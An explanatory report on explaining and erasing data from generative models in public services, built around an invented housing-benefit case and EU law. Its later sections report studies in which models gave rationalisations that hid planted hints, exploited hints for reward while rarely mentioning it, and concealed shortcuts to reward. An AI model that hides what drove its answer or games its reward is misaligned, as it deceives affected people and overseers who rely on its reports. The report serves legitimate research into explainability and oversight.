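# Whether generative AI models can explain their outputs and erase training data, and what follows for public use

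## What the two requirements ask of a generative model

A generative model is an AI model that produces text, images or other content. The best-known kind is the large language model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Public authorities use generative models to summarise files, translate forms, answer residents' questions and sometimes help prepare decisions. Two legal requirements apply to this work. People may ask for the reasons behind a decision about them, and they may ask an organisation to delete the data it holds on them. Lawmakers developed both requirements before generative models existed, with paper files, databases and programs with written rules in mind. A language model works differently from all of these, and it is far from clear how it could meet either requirement.

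The State of California's *Benefits and Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence Report* (2023), which state officials prepared on the governor's orders, warns that both requirements may be hard to meet. It says that it is difficult to extract an explanation from these models that a human can interpret, and that this matters for a government that owes people "sufficient information about decisions that concern constituents". Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem, since models misstate their own reasoning. The report also says that as more Californians use their right to have personal data removed, extracting a resident's information from a model and destroying it might become "difficult or administratively unsustainable".

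The officials still wanted the state to use generative AI for translating forms and explaining program rules to applicants, among many other things. But they considered human review critical when an output leads to a decision about eligibility or "social safety net benefits". State law also defines a class of high-risk automated systems, which assist or replace human discretion in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as decisions about housing. For generative AI in this class, the officials asked for testing before release, monitoring afterwards and a way for people to appeal. They also worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust whatever the machine recommends, which can make human review ineffective.

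Lawyers at the Australian firm Gilbert + Tobin read the Californian study alongside papers from the Australian government and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had sent Australian welfare recipients unlawful debt notices, had written of what AI could do for public services "when done well". The lawyers replied that some things may not be capable of being done well, and listed explainability and the right to be forgotten first. They asked how staff at a call centre or service counter would give a decent plain-language rationale for a model's output. They also asked whether the answer should sometimes be that AI can never be "done well" in government, and left that question open.

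"Explanation" and "erasure" each stand for several different requests, which makes it hard to say whether a generative model can meet them. An invented case helps to separate these requests. Marta lives in a city in the European Union and applies for a housing benefit. The housing office puts her form, her payslips and a letter from her landlord into a language model that it licenses from an outside company. The model produces two paragraphs that recommend refusal because her household income is above the limit, and an official signs the refusal. Some years earlier, a local newspaper had named Marta in a story about evictions. The company that trained the model had collected that story along with much of the rest of the web.

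### How a language model learns and writes

A developer starts with a very large collection of text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers in it. These are the weights, and they start out random. Training then repeats one exercise an enormous number of times. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares this with the token that did come next, and adds up the error:

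L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here θ stands for all the weights and x_t for the token at position t. The lower the probability the model gave the true token, the more that token adds to the error, from almost nothing when the probability is near 1 to a lot when it is near 0. The program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the error, then moves the weights a small step that way (θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the step size). It then repeats this with the next batch of text. Developers usually finish with further training on sample conversations and on people's ratings of answers.

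The model writes by making the same kind of prediction. It computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, based on the text it has been given and what it has written so far. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. After the words "household income is above the" in Marta's assessment, the model might have given "limit" a probability of 70 per cent and "threshold" 20 per cent. Because the pick is random, the same file can produce different wording on a second run, and in a close case perhaps a different recommendation. The State of California listed this as one reason such models are harder to test than ordinary software.

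When the training program reached the eviction story, it changed a vast number of weights by tiny amounts, and every later step changed the same weights again to fit other texts. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much models can store by training them on random strings. Such strings contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has stored some of their content. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of two to four bits across earlier estimates. One letter takes eight bits in plain encoding, and even with good compression a single weight would have room for a few letters at most. A record about a person therefore has to be spread across many weights, each of which is also used for other texts.

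Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights, about 32 gigabytes on disk, trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly one two-thousandth of that text. This is an extrapolation, because the largest model they trained had 1.5 billion weights. The model can retain most of the text only as general patterns, such as how refusal letters usually run. It can reproduce some passages exactly or nearly exactly, which researchers call memorisation. Nobody can tell by reading the weights whether Marta's story is one of those passages.

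For a related reason, a language model contains no written rule that explains its output. An older benefits program contains a line such as "if household income exceeds the limit, refuse", and a lawyer can point to it. The code that runs a language model mostly multiplies and adds large tables of numbers, and it is the same code whether the output is a benefit assessment or a sonnet. Everything specific to Marta's case happens in the numbers. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), published by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says that a model learns its own strategies during training and that these "arrive inscrutable to us". Joshua Batson, a researcher at the company, says in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* that inside the model "it's just a bunch of numbers". Something in that arithmetic made "above the limit" a likely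 continuation for Marta's file, but no programmer wrote it down as a rule.

### What Marta could mean by an explanation

Marta writes to the housing office and asks for an explanation. She may want a general account of how the system works, including the fact that the office uses a language model, which documents go into it, how its output is used and how often it is wrong. The State of California told its agencies to provide a similar account, in plain language, of how a service uses generative AI. Any authority can provide one, because it describes a procedure and doesn't require looking inside the model. But every applicant would receive the same text, so Marta would learn nothing about her own file.

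More likely she wants to know why the model recommended refusal for *her*. That is a request for an explanation of the process, which is how the model got from this input to this output. Perhaps her payslips decided it, or the landlord's letter, or her surname. The explanation is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it names the factors that really produced the output. California's warning about misstated reasoning applies here, because the model can always produce a fluent explanation of itself, whether or not it is faithful. The office can partly check the explanation with a counterfactual test, in which it changes a single fact in the file, runs the model again and sees whether the recommendation changes. It would need to do this several times because of the random picks. A change that persists is evidence that the fact matters, though it doesn't show how the model used it.

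If Marta doubts the eviction story, she wants to know what data the model drew on. The office can list every document it gave the model. But it never saw the training text, and the company that did has no index linking outputs to their sources. California's officials counted the difficulty of tracing sources among the risks that are new with generative AI. Data attribution is the attempt to estimate which training examples contributed to an output.

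The authority can also give its reasons for the decision. A proper letter might state that Marta's household earns 2,310 euros a month, that the limit is 2,100, and that the office counted her brother's wages because he lives at her address. Marta can challenge that by showing that her brother moved out in March, or by arguing that the rules do not count siblings. A court can review the authority's reasons, and an official who has worked through the file can give them without knowing anything about a model's weights.

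People accept an official's good reasons without knowing how the official's brain produced them, and the same standard largely works for an office that uses a model. It fails when the official copies the model's paragraphs into the letter without working through the file. The letter then appears to give reasons, but no person has weighed them. Even a conscientious reviewer starts from the model's recommendation and may find respectable grounds for a result that Marta's surname produced. How much Marta needs an explanation of the process therefore depends on how independent the human decision was, which she cannot tell from the letter.

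### What she could mean by erasure

Marta also wants the eviction story gone. The company's easiest option is to delete it from the training dataset. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a training dataset behaves much like a database, so an engineer can search it for Marta's name and remove the story. The next model the company trains on that dataset won't learn from the story, but the model the housing office uses today will stay the same.

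Removing the story's influence on the weights is far harder. The company would have to turn its present model into the one it would have had without the story. According to Bogen and colleagues, there is no clean way to find and delete a training example in the weights. The dependable method is to train a new model on the reduced dataset, which is often too expensive to be practical at today's scale. Thousands of other people may ask for the same thing, and even if the company grouped their requests, it would have to retrain repeatedly.

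Even a new model might produce claims about Marta. In one of the paper's examples, a developer removes a person's records and retrains the model. A user then enters that person's address and some demographic details, and the model produces sensitive information about her health because it has learned from data about many similar people. In Marta's case, the model might confidently guess that she has rent arrears, which could hurt her even though the training data no longer contains any text about her.

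The company could instead stop the story from appearing in outputs, by putting a filter around the model or by training it further to decline questions about Marta. This approach, called suppression, is quick and comparatively cheap, and Bogen and colleagues note that most methods called "unlearning" for generative AI are of this type. A filter leaves the model's weights unchanged, and an unusual prompt may get around it. Bogen and colleagues also observe that a filter against Spiderman has to be able to recognise Spiderman. By the same logic, a filter against Marta's name has to contain her name, which is an awkward side effect.

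Whether suppression would satisfy her depends on what concerns her. If she worries that a future landlord will ask a chatbot about her, a good filter solves most of the problem. It does not help if she objects to the company having her data at all. Nor does it help if she believes the story biased the housing office's assessment, because the story could push the recommendation towards refusal without appearing in the text.

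### What European law gives her

Three articles of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) are relevant to these requirements. Article 15 lets a person find out whether an organisation processes data about her and obtain a copy. If a decision is fully automated, she also has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Article 17 lets her demand erasure on certain grounds, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data or has processed it unlawfully. Exceptions include official tasks in the public interest. Article 22 protects her from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists the exceptions to that protection in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*: her express consent,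 the needs of a contract, or a law that authorises the processing. These exceptions require safeguards, such as a right to have a human step in.

Marta's rights depend largely on whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing. If the official only signed the model's text, she can invoke Article 22 and ask for the logic under Article 15. If the official actually reviewed the file, Article 22 no longer applies, and her claim to the logic is much weaker. The human reviewer that California wants for benefit decisions could therefore leave a European applicant with less right to ask about the model. She would still have a claim to the authority's own reasons, mainly under her country's administrative law. In a case on credit scoring, the EU's highest court has considered what "meaningful information" must contain.

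To request erasure, she has to approach both the city and the company. The city can probably keep her application, since it needs the file for an official task. Her complaint about the eviction story is a matter for the company, but the company may not have all the information it needs to deal with it. The EU training chapter *Data Protection and Large Language Models* explains that a model's provider can alter it but often does not know the setting in which others use it, while the organisation using it knows the setting but usually cannot alter the model. Bogen and colleagues also describe it as still very much up for debate whether Article 17 applies to the weights at all, though machine learning researchers often assume that it does.

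EU lawmakers may soon write part of an answer into the regulation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to it, including a new paragraph on sensitive data, such as health records, that turns up in training sets or models. The draft, which the Council of European Dentists (2026) reproduced, would require the organisation responsible to remove such data. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the organisation would at least have to keep the data out of outputs and prevent its disclosure to others. The Commission had memorised data in mind and reasoned that removing it might require "re-engineering" the model, in words that Pinsent Masons quoted. The draft would in effect accept suppression where removing data from the weights takes too much effort. The member states agreed their own negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *EU member states finalize negotiating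 stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 2026) reported that this position provides for new safeguards when developers train AI on sensitive data. The European Parliament should settle its position in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), and only then can the three institutions begin to negotiate a final text.

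## The credit-scoring ruling on what an explanation must contain

The GDPR doesn't specify how much "meaningful information" a person must receive about a fully automated decision. The leading ruling on this question is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The case concerned a credit score, not a generative model, but the Court interpreted the regulation in general terms that cover any system making such decisions from personal data.

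### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind her score. The company went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell her more than it already had because of a trade secret.

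The company had told CK very little, mainly that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, and CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce it. The city refused because it thought the company had done enough, although the company had sent her nothing new since the ruling. She then sued in Vienna's administrative court.

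That court appointed an expert to determine what the company had to tell her. The expert wanted it to disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. She had good reason to check it, because the information she had received showed a very good credit standing, while the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month. The Vienna court asked the CJEU what the law required.

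### What the Court required

The CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The judges derived this from the purpose of the right. A person may express her view of an automated decision and contest it, but she can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for it.

Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court therefore did not adopt the expert's list. It also held that, however complex the operations are, the company must explain them in a way that lets CK understand which of her data it used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used them.

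For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a description of the extent to which different data would have led to a different result. For example, the company might tell her that it would have approved her if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. This is a counterfactual explanation, and a person can act on it without any mathematics. The Vienna court has to decide whether it is enough in her case.

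The most demanding word in the judgment is "actually", because it means the explanation must be faithful to how the company produced the score. A company can easily write a plausible list of criteria that has little to do with that process. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting did not fit the refusal, and the CJEU held that if the Vienna court finds such a discrepancy, the company must explain how the actual profiling reached its result.

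This is difficult for an office that uses a language model, because its description of the procedure would be the same for every applicant and it has no written principles to cite. The Court does not accept complexity as an excuse, so the office can't simply point to the model's billions of weights. Its best option seems to be showing how different data would change the output, because this only requires running the model again.

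The Court also held that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure applies if the information contains other people's personal data. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule wherever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. The Court's procedure is sensible for a scoring formula, because a judge with an expert can read the formula and check the company's explanation against it. But a judge would learn nothing from the many gigabytes of numbers that make up a language model's weights. Permission to run the model on altered files would be much more useful.

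### When an official signs the model's draft

The ruling may still concern the housing office even though an official signed Marta's refusal. In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet produced the score and the phone operator refused the contract. The Court had already considered this kind of arrangement in a German case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA ruling after the credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will meet payment commitments, and banks use this number when they decide on loans. The Court held that producing the number is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it, even when people at the bank are involved. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the judges noted a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

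The law firm Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* describes the gap applicants would have faced without this ruling. The agency would have owed no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not have given one because it generally doesn't have the information. The CJEU had paused CK's case to wait for the SCHUFA ruling, but the Vienna court did not withdraw its questions afterwards. The German case had settled whether a score can be a decision, but not what an explanation of it must contain.

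SCHUFA passed a number to a separate company, whereas Marta's model writes two paragraphs for an official in the same office, so a court could treat the two cases differently. But the court's reasoning about SCHUFA applies fairly well to the model too. If officials adopt its recommendation almost every time, their signatures have little effect on the outcome, and the draft may count as the decision.

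The obvious evidence is how often officials depart from the draft. If the model recommends 1,000 refusals in a year and officials overturn eight, that resembles the SCHUFA pattern. It doesn't prove that they rely on the model, because most of the cases may be simple and officials who worked through the files themselves might have reached the same result. The office could test this by slipping invented files with deliberately wrong drafts into the officials' work and counting how many they catch. If officials sign most of the wrong drafts, the office can hardly claim that a person makes the decisions.

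According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions*, a commentary by another law firm, the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. Marta would therefore not have to object first. The office would need to show that an exception covers its system, most likely a national law, since a housing benefit is not a contract. She could also demand the kind of explanation the Court required for CK.

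In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. The article would state when organisations *may* take fully automated decisions, on the same three grounds that now serve as exceptions. The practical change is that an organisation could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it instead. That would help CK's phone operator far more than Marta's housing office. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, noted in August that most changes in the wider package would take effect three days after publication. Parliament has yet to settle its position, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

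### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right that applies whether or not a decision was fully automated. *Article 86*, published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, sets out the conditions. An organisation must have made a decision about a person on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system, and the system must have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, other than critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The Annex III uses include employment, education, migration and access to essential services, which should cover a housing benefit.

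She can then ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". This wording sounds closer to reasons for a decision than to an explanation of the process. The housing office could answer that the model recommended refusal, an official checked the payslips, and the household earns too much, without knowing why the model recommended refusal.

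*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), argues that the reasoning in CK's case should also guide Article 86. It says the explanation should cover the specific data and how the system used them to reach the outcome, so that people can recognise a violation of their rights and complain. This is a reasonable argument from the purpose of the right, but the wording of Article 86 doesn't clearly require that much. Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide an equivalent right. BEUC takes this to mean that it doesn't apply where the GDPR right to an explanation does. On that reading, Article 86 would mainly help someone like Marta when a human review was real enough to take the decision outside Article 22.

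Whether the office's system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. The Commission's draft guidelines, as Kowalski summarises them, treat human involvement as irrelevant. Supervision by an official is one of the duties that come with a high-risk system, so it can't also exempt a system from the category. There is an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a preparatory task, and the provider assesses for itself whether it qualifies. VinciWorks' *EU publishes landmark high-risk AI guidance as compliance clock resets* reports that systems which profile individuals generally can't use this exception, and a model that assesses Marta's economic situation probably profiles her. The provider therefore probably couldn't qualify by describing a model that drafts recommendations as a tool for preparing files.

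It is hard to say when she can first use Article 86. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, the date the Austrian Sozialministerium's consumer manual, *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), had given for Article 86. Days before, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending text, available in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on paper it has applied since August 2026.

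But Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, is in the postponed part. According to a working document of the Council of the EU on the original proposal, no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. Article 86 may therefore already be in application but have no systems to cover. In practice, the earliest Marta could rely on it is 2 December 2027.

She may have to wait longer. Under the amended transition rules, also reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act generally applies to a high-risk system already in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the housing office keeps its present system unchanged, it could argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 until then.

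### A counterfactual test on Marta's file

Suppose the office decides to find out whether Marta's income was behind the recommendation. It takes the file, the instructions and the version of the model it used for her, and runs the model 100 times. Then it makes a copy of the file in which the household earns 2,050 euros instead of 2,310, just below the limit of 2,100, and runs the model another 100 times. An official reads the outputs and counts the refusals. With the real income, the model recommends refusal in 91 runs, and with the lower income in 14. (All of these figures are invented.)

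The difference is 77 percentage points. Another 200 runs would give slightly different counts, and the office needs to know how much of the difference could be luck. The usual estimate of this uncertainty, the standard error, is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂] = √[0.91 × 0.09/100 + 0.14 × 0.86/100] ≈ 0.045

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of refusals and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of runs. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 68 to 86 points. Luck can't plausibly account for that. The office can tell Marta that with a household income of 2,050 euros and the rest of her file unchanged, the system would probably not have recommended refusal.

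It could also lower the income in steps. If the refusals stay near 90 down to 2,110 euros and drop sharply at 2,090, the model behaves as though it applied the legal limit. If they drop sharply at 2,250, the model is not following that limit, even though the first test looked fine.

In 14 runs the model recommended refusing an applicant who was under the limit, and in nine it did not recommend refusing an applicant who was over the limit. An older benefits program with a written rule would have refused the applicant in all 100 runs over the limit and in none of the runs under it. The office might find that the 14 outputs mention the landlord's letter, which it could then vary too.

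Suppose Marta suspects that her surname affected the decision. The office replaces it with one that suggests a different origin, leaves the income at 2,310, and counts 84 refusals instead of 91. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about minus 2 to plus 16 points, so the test can't distinguish a real effect from no effect. If the office ran each version 1,000 times and got the same refusal rates, the interval would run from about 4 to 10 points, and the office would have a discrimination problem. An office that reported only the smaller test could truthfully say it had found no significant effect.

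### Where the test falls short

A credit formula has a single field for income, but the income in Marta's file appears on both the form and the payslips, and includes her brother's wages. If the office changes only the form, the contradiction with the payslips may affect the model's output. If the office removes the brother's wages to reach 2,050 euros, it also changes who contributes to the household. Changing "one fact" in a text therefore requires decisions that can affect the result.

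The model's calculations also change with wording, even between "2,310 euros a month" and "27,720 euros a year", which state the same income. The office should therefore also run the model on several rewordings of the original file that keep the facts the same. If rewording alone changes the refusal rate by ten percentage points, a seven-point difference after a change of surname is weak evidence that the surname mattered.

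Random sampling also limits what the test can show about Marta's own case. The test measures how the model tends to respond to her file, but she received a single output. If the model recommends refusal in 52 runs out of 100, the office has to mention chance to explain the decision honestly, and a decision that rests on chance would probably not satisfy her. The office could make the output more repeatable by setting the software always to pick the most probable token, but that would also hide how close the case was.

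The company that supplies the model may also replace it or change its hidden instructions without telling customers. If Marta asks in November about a recommendation from June, the office may test a different model. Even an accurate result could then fail the Court's standard, because it would not describe the procedure *actually* applied to her. The office would need a contract that keeps the old version available and a record of the version, settings and full input for every case.

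The hardest limit is the number of things the office could vary. Dun & Bradstreet used a limited set of factors on CK, such as date of birth, address and sex, but a landlord's letter has no such list. The model might respond to the letter's tone, a spelling mistake or the order of the documents. Even if the office settles on 20 facts with two versions each, there are 1,048,576 possible files, and running each 100 times would take about 105 million runs. Testing the facts one at a time is manageable, but it misses effects that appear only in combination, such as a surname that matters only when the income is near the limit. It also risks false alarms, because even if none of the 20 facts had any effect, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one test would look significant at the usual 95 per cent level.

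The office therefore has to choose what to test. It can start with the facts that the benefit rules make relevant and the characteristics that discrimination law forbids it to use. Those tests would not reveal that a model was responding to the landlord's tone. If the office could trust the model's answer, asking it which facts mattered would shorten the search considerably.

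## Asking the model for its reasons

The housing office can ask the model why it recommended refusing Marta's application, and it will get a fluent answer within seconds. It can ask after the recommendation, or have the model write out its reasoning before making one. Researchers call this written reasoning a *chain of thought*. Developers now also train *reasoning models*, which routinely produce a long chain of thought before they answer.

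Reasoning written before the recommendation is more likely to be faithful, because the recommendation then depends partly on it. But the whole file is still in the input, so Marta's surname could push the recommendation towards refusal directly, or steer the reasoning towards unfavourable points, without appearing in the reasoning.

Nobody can detect this just by reading the explanation. A researcher has to know beforehand what influenced the output, which is easiest if she plants the influence herself.

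### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added cues to the prompts that favoured a particular answer. In some prompts a supposed expert suggested the answer, and in others the positions of the answers in the worked examples followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted accordingly, but their explanations never mentioned the cues. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, the models generally offered rationalisations instead.

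Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar experiment on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science.

The researchers used six kinds of hint. A Stanford professor might favour an answer, or the conversation might show the model having already given it. Every worked example might have a mark beside the favoured option. The answer might also appear in data tags attached to the question, or in a snippet of grading code. In the sixth kind, a message stated that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, then gave the answer.

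Young reports that when the hint had influenced the answer, Claude mentioned it in only 25 per cent of cases and R1 in 39 per cent. Explanations that left the hint out also tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so an official shouldn't assume that a long explanation is complete.

### One question worked through

In an invented example, a researcher asks a model which planet has the shortest day, with the options (A) Mercury, (B) Earth, (C) Jupiter and (D) Saturn. Without any hint, the model answers C, which is correct. When she asks again and adds that a Stanford astronomer favours D, the model answers D and writes that Saturn spins fastest because it is the least dense planet.

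The answer has moved to the hinted option, so she counts it as influenced by the hint. The reasoning doesn't mention the astronomer, so she counts the hint as undisclosed. If the model had stayed with C, moved to B, or picked D before it saw any hint, she would have left the case out. The rate is

disclosure rate = (influenced answers whose reasoning mentions the hint) / (all influenced answers)

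Suppose she does this with 100 questions. The model's answer changes to the hinted option on 40 of them, and its reasoning mentions the hint on 10 of those 40. The disclosure rate is 10/40, or 25 per cent, because the other 60 questions are not counted.

Some of the 40 moves may be due to chance, because a model's answers can vary between runs. The Anthropic researchers corrected for this by looking at moves to options that nobody had hinted at. If six answers had moved to the two remaining options, three to each, probably about three of the 40 moves to the hinted option were also due to chance. That would leave 37 moves caused by the hint and a rate of 27 per cent.

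### How far the rate depends on the test

Young ran a larger version of the experiment on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. He used 498 questions and six similar kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The five text-based kinds changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning disclosed the hint in 7,161 of these, or 69.7 per cent. Disclosure rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and were not clearly higher for larger models.

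R1, one of the 12 models, had a rate of 74.8 per cent, nearly twice what Anthropic had found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the company hosting R1 may have updated it, and that his judge was more generous. The method of judging greatly affects the rate. Young got the figure of 69.7 per cent by using another language model to judge whether the answer really depended on the hint. A second method, which first searched the reasoning for telltale phrases, gave 82.6 per cent for the same cases. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3 and 98.9 per cent. If a vendor tells the housing office that its model discloses 90 per cent of what influences it, the office should ask which influences the vendor tested and how it counted a disclosure.

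Disclosure also varied widely with the kind of hint. The models disclosed the stolen answer key in 79.4 per cent of cases, the professor's opinion in 53.9 per cent and their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5 per cent. The professor's opinion is the closest of these to what a benefits file might contain. If Marta's landlord writes that the household plainly earns too much, he appears to know, and the model might adopt his opinion without mentioning him. An earlier refusal in the file might have a similar effect to the model's supposed earlier answer. But nobody has shown that these rates, which come from exam questions, also apply to benefits files.

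An official who reads only the model's two paragraphs could also miss an influence that the model had written down in its reasoning. Young searched for hint-related words separately in the reasoning and in the final answer. They appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6 per cent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but a short final answer may just leave out most of the reasoning. Several providers show their customers only a summary of the reasoning, so the office may not be able to read the full text.

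### What further training changes

Developers commonly train reasoning models by outcome. The model attempts a problem, and if the final answer is right, the training program rewards it and adjusts the weights to favour whatever produced the reward. According to Young, when the Anthropic researchers tried this, the disclosure rate rose modestly and then levelled off. Such training might make the reasoning more faithful because the model has to rely on it to get hard problems right.

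In another experiment, models learned during training to exploit hints for reward. They came to use the hints more, but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. This is not very surprising, since the reward depended on the answer and so nothing in the training favoured mentioning where it came from.

Training that acts directly on a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning a less complete account of what the model did. In one small run of this kind, the model left 36.4 per cent of its shortcuts to the reward unmentioned, up from 11.2 per cent, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

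### Tasks that need written reasoning

A hint such as "the professor says D" is so simple that a model can use it without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that this makes hint tests too pessimistic. If a model needs written steps to solve a problem, those steps should appear in its text.

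To test this, METR's researchers collected mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, so guessing was very unlikely to work. The researchers added clues of varying difficulty. In one, an email describes a donkey that bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8, and a reply mentions that adding 4 to the solution gives the target answer. The model has to work out that the pasta was 11 inches long, so the answer to its own problem is 15.

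The researchers examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning. A model plausibly failed both to show its steps and to mention the clue in only three runs, which the researchers thought might be labelling errors. They also had a second model read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and judge whether the first model had used one. The second model identified 99.3 per cent of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the runs without.

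These results are impressive, but METR's standard was looser than Anthropic's. A model passed if it showed the main steps, even if it lied about where they came from. The models did not reliably meet the stricter standard of mentioning the clue, even when the clues were complex. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt, because the models otherwise tended to ignore the clues.

For Marta's file, this suggests that the written reasoning will probably show how the model calculated the household's income, particularly if it had to combine several payslips and decide whether a brother counts. A reaction to a surname or a landlord's tone needs no steps, so it may not appear there, and it is also harder to detect. METR's detector could compare a real solution to a mathematics problem with a text that took the answer from somewhere else, but an assessment influenced by the surname may cite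 the same payslips as one that isn't.

Researchers also dispute what a missing hint proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A few sentences can't describe all of a vast calculation, so any explanation leaves something out. When the researchers gave models more room to write, the share of explanations that mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90 per cent in some settings. They also found that an unmentioned hint can act through the written reasoning, by changing what the model writes. That is a fair objection to the claim that the written reasoning plays no part in producing the answer. It doesn't help Marta much, because an explanation can be accurate as far as it goes and still omit her surname, which is what she asked about.

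### Predicting the model from its explanation

An explanation can be useful even if it is incomplete. If the model tells Marta that her income decided the matter, she should be able to predict that a lower income would have changed the recommendation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave a model a short profile, for example of a patient who may have heart disease, and recorded its answer and explanation. A second model, the predictor, then had to guess how the first would answer for a real profile that differed in at most two features. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. Their score is

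NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

where A stands for the share of correct guesses and NSG for normalised simulatability gain. Suppose the predictor gets 80 per cent right without the explanation and 86 per cent with it. The explanation has then corrected six of every 20 mistakes, and the score is 0.30.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of profiles, the explanations removed 11 to 37 per cent of the mistakes. They also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

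The effect seems to hold for human readers too. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people and language models to predict a "robot's" answers to yes-or-no questions. Both did better after reading its explanations. On average, the weaker of the two language models gained about 30 percentage points and the stronger about 15, since the stronger one already predicted well. Explanations written after the answer helped about as much as reasoning written before it. However, the questions tested general knowledge, and an explanation that shows what information about cheetahs a model uses may help more than one that shows how a landlord's letter affects its answer.

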